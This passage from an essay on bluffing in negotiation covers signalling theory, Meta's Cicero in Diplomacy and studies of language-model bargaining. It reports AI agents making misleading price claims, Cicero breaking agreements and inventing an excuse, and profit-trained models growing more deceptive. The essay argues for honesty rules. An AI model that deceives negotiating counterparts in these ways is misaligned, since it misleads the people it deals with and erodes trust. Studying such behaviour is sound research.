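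The seller could promise to pay the buyer a penalty if her $140 offer turns out to be false. If she is telling the truth, the promise costs her nothing. If she is lying and the buyer challenges her 40% of the time, a $20 penalty reduces the value of the lie from +$8 to zero. But the promise may also make buyers more trusting. If they challenge only 10% of such claims, the penalty has to be $170 to do the same. A guarantee therefore protects buyers only if some of them keep challenging claims or the penalty is very large.

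In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, whereas a poker player in equilibrium has to bluff. The difference probably comes from what the strong side wants. A player with a winning hand hopes for a call, so she doesn't want to distinguish herself from a bluffer. A state that is willing to fight would still rather see its opponent back down, so it will send a costly signal that a bluffer wouldn't copy. In the model, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Real leaders sometimes bluff with costly signals, which Fearon calls a puzzle.

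### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the game with people over text chat. It predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation, using a model trained on records of human games. A planning step then adjusted the predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, while keeping them close to how people usually play. Cicero chose its own moves in response and wrote messages to fit its plan.

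*AI Deception* (2023) disputes Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When its servers went down for ten minutes, it explained its absence with a story about a girlfriend.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Cicero made a new plan every turn, so it could have broken an agreement because its plan changed rather than because it had lied. The story about the girlfriend was plainly false, but it had nothing to do with any move on the board. The examples show that Cicero wasn't reliably honest, but they don't show how often it deceived people, because critics selected them.

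*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports on about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but was weak at deception and persuasion, so its wins don't seem to have come from bluffing well.

### Language models that bargain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is the most detailed test of bargaining with hidden prices. Two copies of a language model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price, the buyer had a higher maximum, and each earned the difference between its limit and the final price. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they made a deal at the midpoint of the two prices.

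In some trials only one side knew both limits. The uninformed side did better with all five models, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain from trade. Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). It also scored the uninformed side's credulity from 0 (ignores all claims) to 4 (trusts completely).

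| Model | Share won by an uninformed buyer | Share won by an uninformed seller | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
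| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

A score of 1 means a statement was misleading but technically true. In one trial, a seller who could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. Outright lies were rare, though one seller claimed that its minimum price was about $1 higher than it really was.

Despite these misleading claims, the uninformed side won the larger share of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happened because the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards it. In one passage they instead attribute the uneven prices to concessions by credulous, uninformed bargainers, but that can't be right because those bargainers got the better prices. The experiment can't show whether more dishonest models earn more, because each model played only against itself. One copy's gain was the other's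 loss, so every model averaged about half the surplus.

At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so the misleading claims prevented few deals. But the design made agreement easy, because the buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, and the price ranges given to the models implied this. In a real negotiation, a buyer may have good reason to think no deal is possible.

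The results changed when the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own share of the surplus. Against an untrained seller, the trained buyer moved the average price in its favour by 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one case the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing.

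When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it made fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available surplus. This is evidence that rewarding profit can prevent agreements, but lies may not be the cause. In the published example, the trained model's messages were as bland as before, but its prices went beyond what the other side could accept.

*PieArena* (2026) finds a small advantage for the side that lies more. Across 3,270 negotiations between language models, a one-standard-deviation difference in lying was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the surplus for the side that lied more. A similar difference in reputation was associated with 1.8 points less for the side with the better reputation. These figures cover only negotiations that ended in a mutually beneficial deal, so they leave out any deals that lying prevented.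 For a negotiator who would otherwise win half the surplus, lying would lose its 1.9-point advantage if it made a deal about four percentage points less likely.

Language models seem to mislead by default, and permission to do so may not help them win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bidding against each other had deception rates above 84% even when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, the deception density of GPT-5's messages rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but it didn't win more often. In longer bidding games, a group of strong models won 80% of the time without explicit permission and 66% with it.

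These high rates may not apply to every current model. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested newer models in a game without bargaining, where one agent has information about a "death room" that the others lack. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. The uninformed agents didn't fare much better when the informed one was honest. At least one of them entered the room in 94% of all runs, and of the kinds of behaviour the researchers distinguished, only "Disclosed" had a different rate. Each run had several uninformed agents, so one doubter is enough to produce this result, but it still suggests that honest warnings can fail between language models as they did in 1914.

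### Should an AI negotiator bluff?

Concealing a reserve price, the worst price one would accept, is a normal part of bargaining. If a seller reveals that she would take $100, the buyer has little reason to offer much more. An agent can keep its limit private without saying anything false. On the scale used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, this kind of silence gets a neutral score of 2.

The case for also allowing false claims is that the other side may expect them. If a buyer assumes that every seller inflates her outside offer by $10, he will treat a real offer of $140 as $130. An honest agent then loses money for its client unless it can show that it is honest.

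Verifying claims would solve this for outside offers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Buyers can then learn from a seller's silence. A seller with an excellent offer shows it, so buyers assume that anyone who stays silent has something worse. The seller with the next best offer then shows hers, and so on, until silence suggests that a seller has no offer. Verification therefore helps clients with good alternatives and hurts those who were relying on the buyer's uncertainty. It does less for reserve prices, because no document may prove the lowest price someone would accept.

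The strongest practical reason to forbid false claims is that a company may use the same agent in thousands of negotiations, so a lie exposed in one can reduce trust in all the others. Similarly, a firm that gives way in the first of 20 markets can hurt its position in the other 19. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also point out that their model became more deceptive even though it was rewarded only for profit. They argue that agents trained this way need honesty constraints or specific training before deployment.

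A reasonable rule would let an agent refuse to disclose its limit but forbid it to invent offers or make threats it doesn't intend to carry out. In the example, an agent selling one machine to a stranger would give up $8 by following this rule. If being caught bluffing would cost the agent $25 in later deals, the rule would save it $2.
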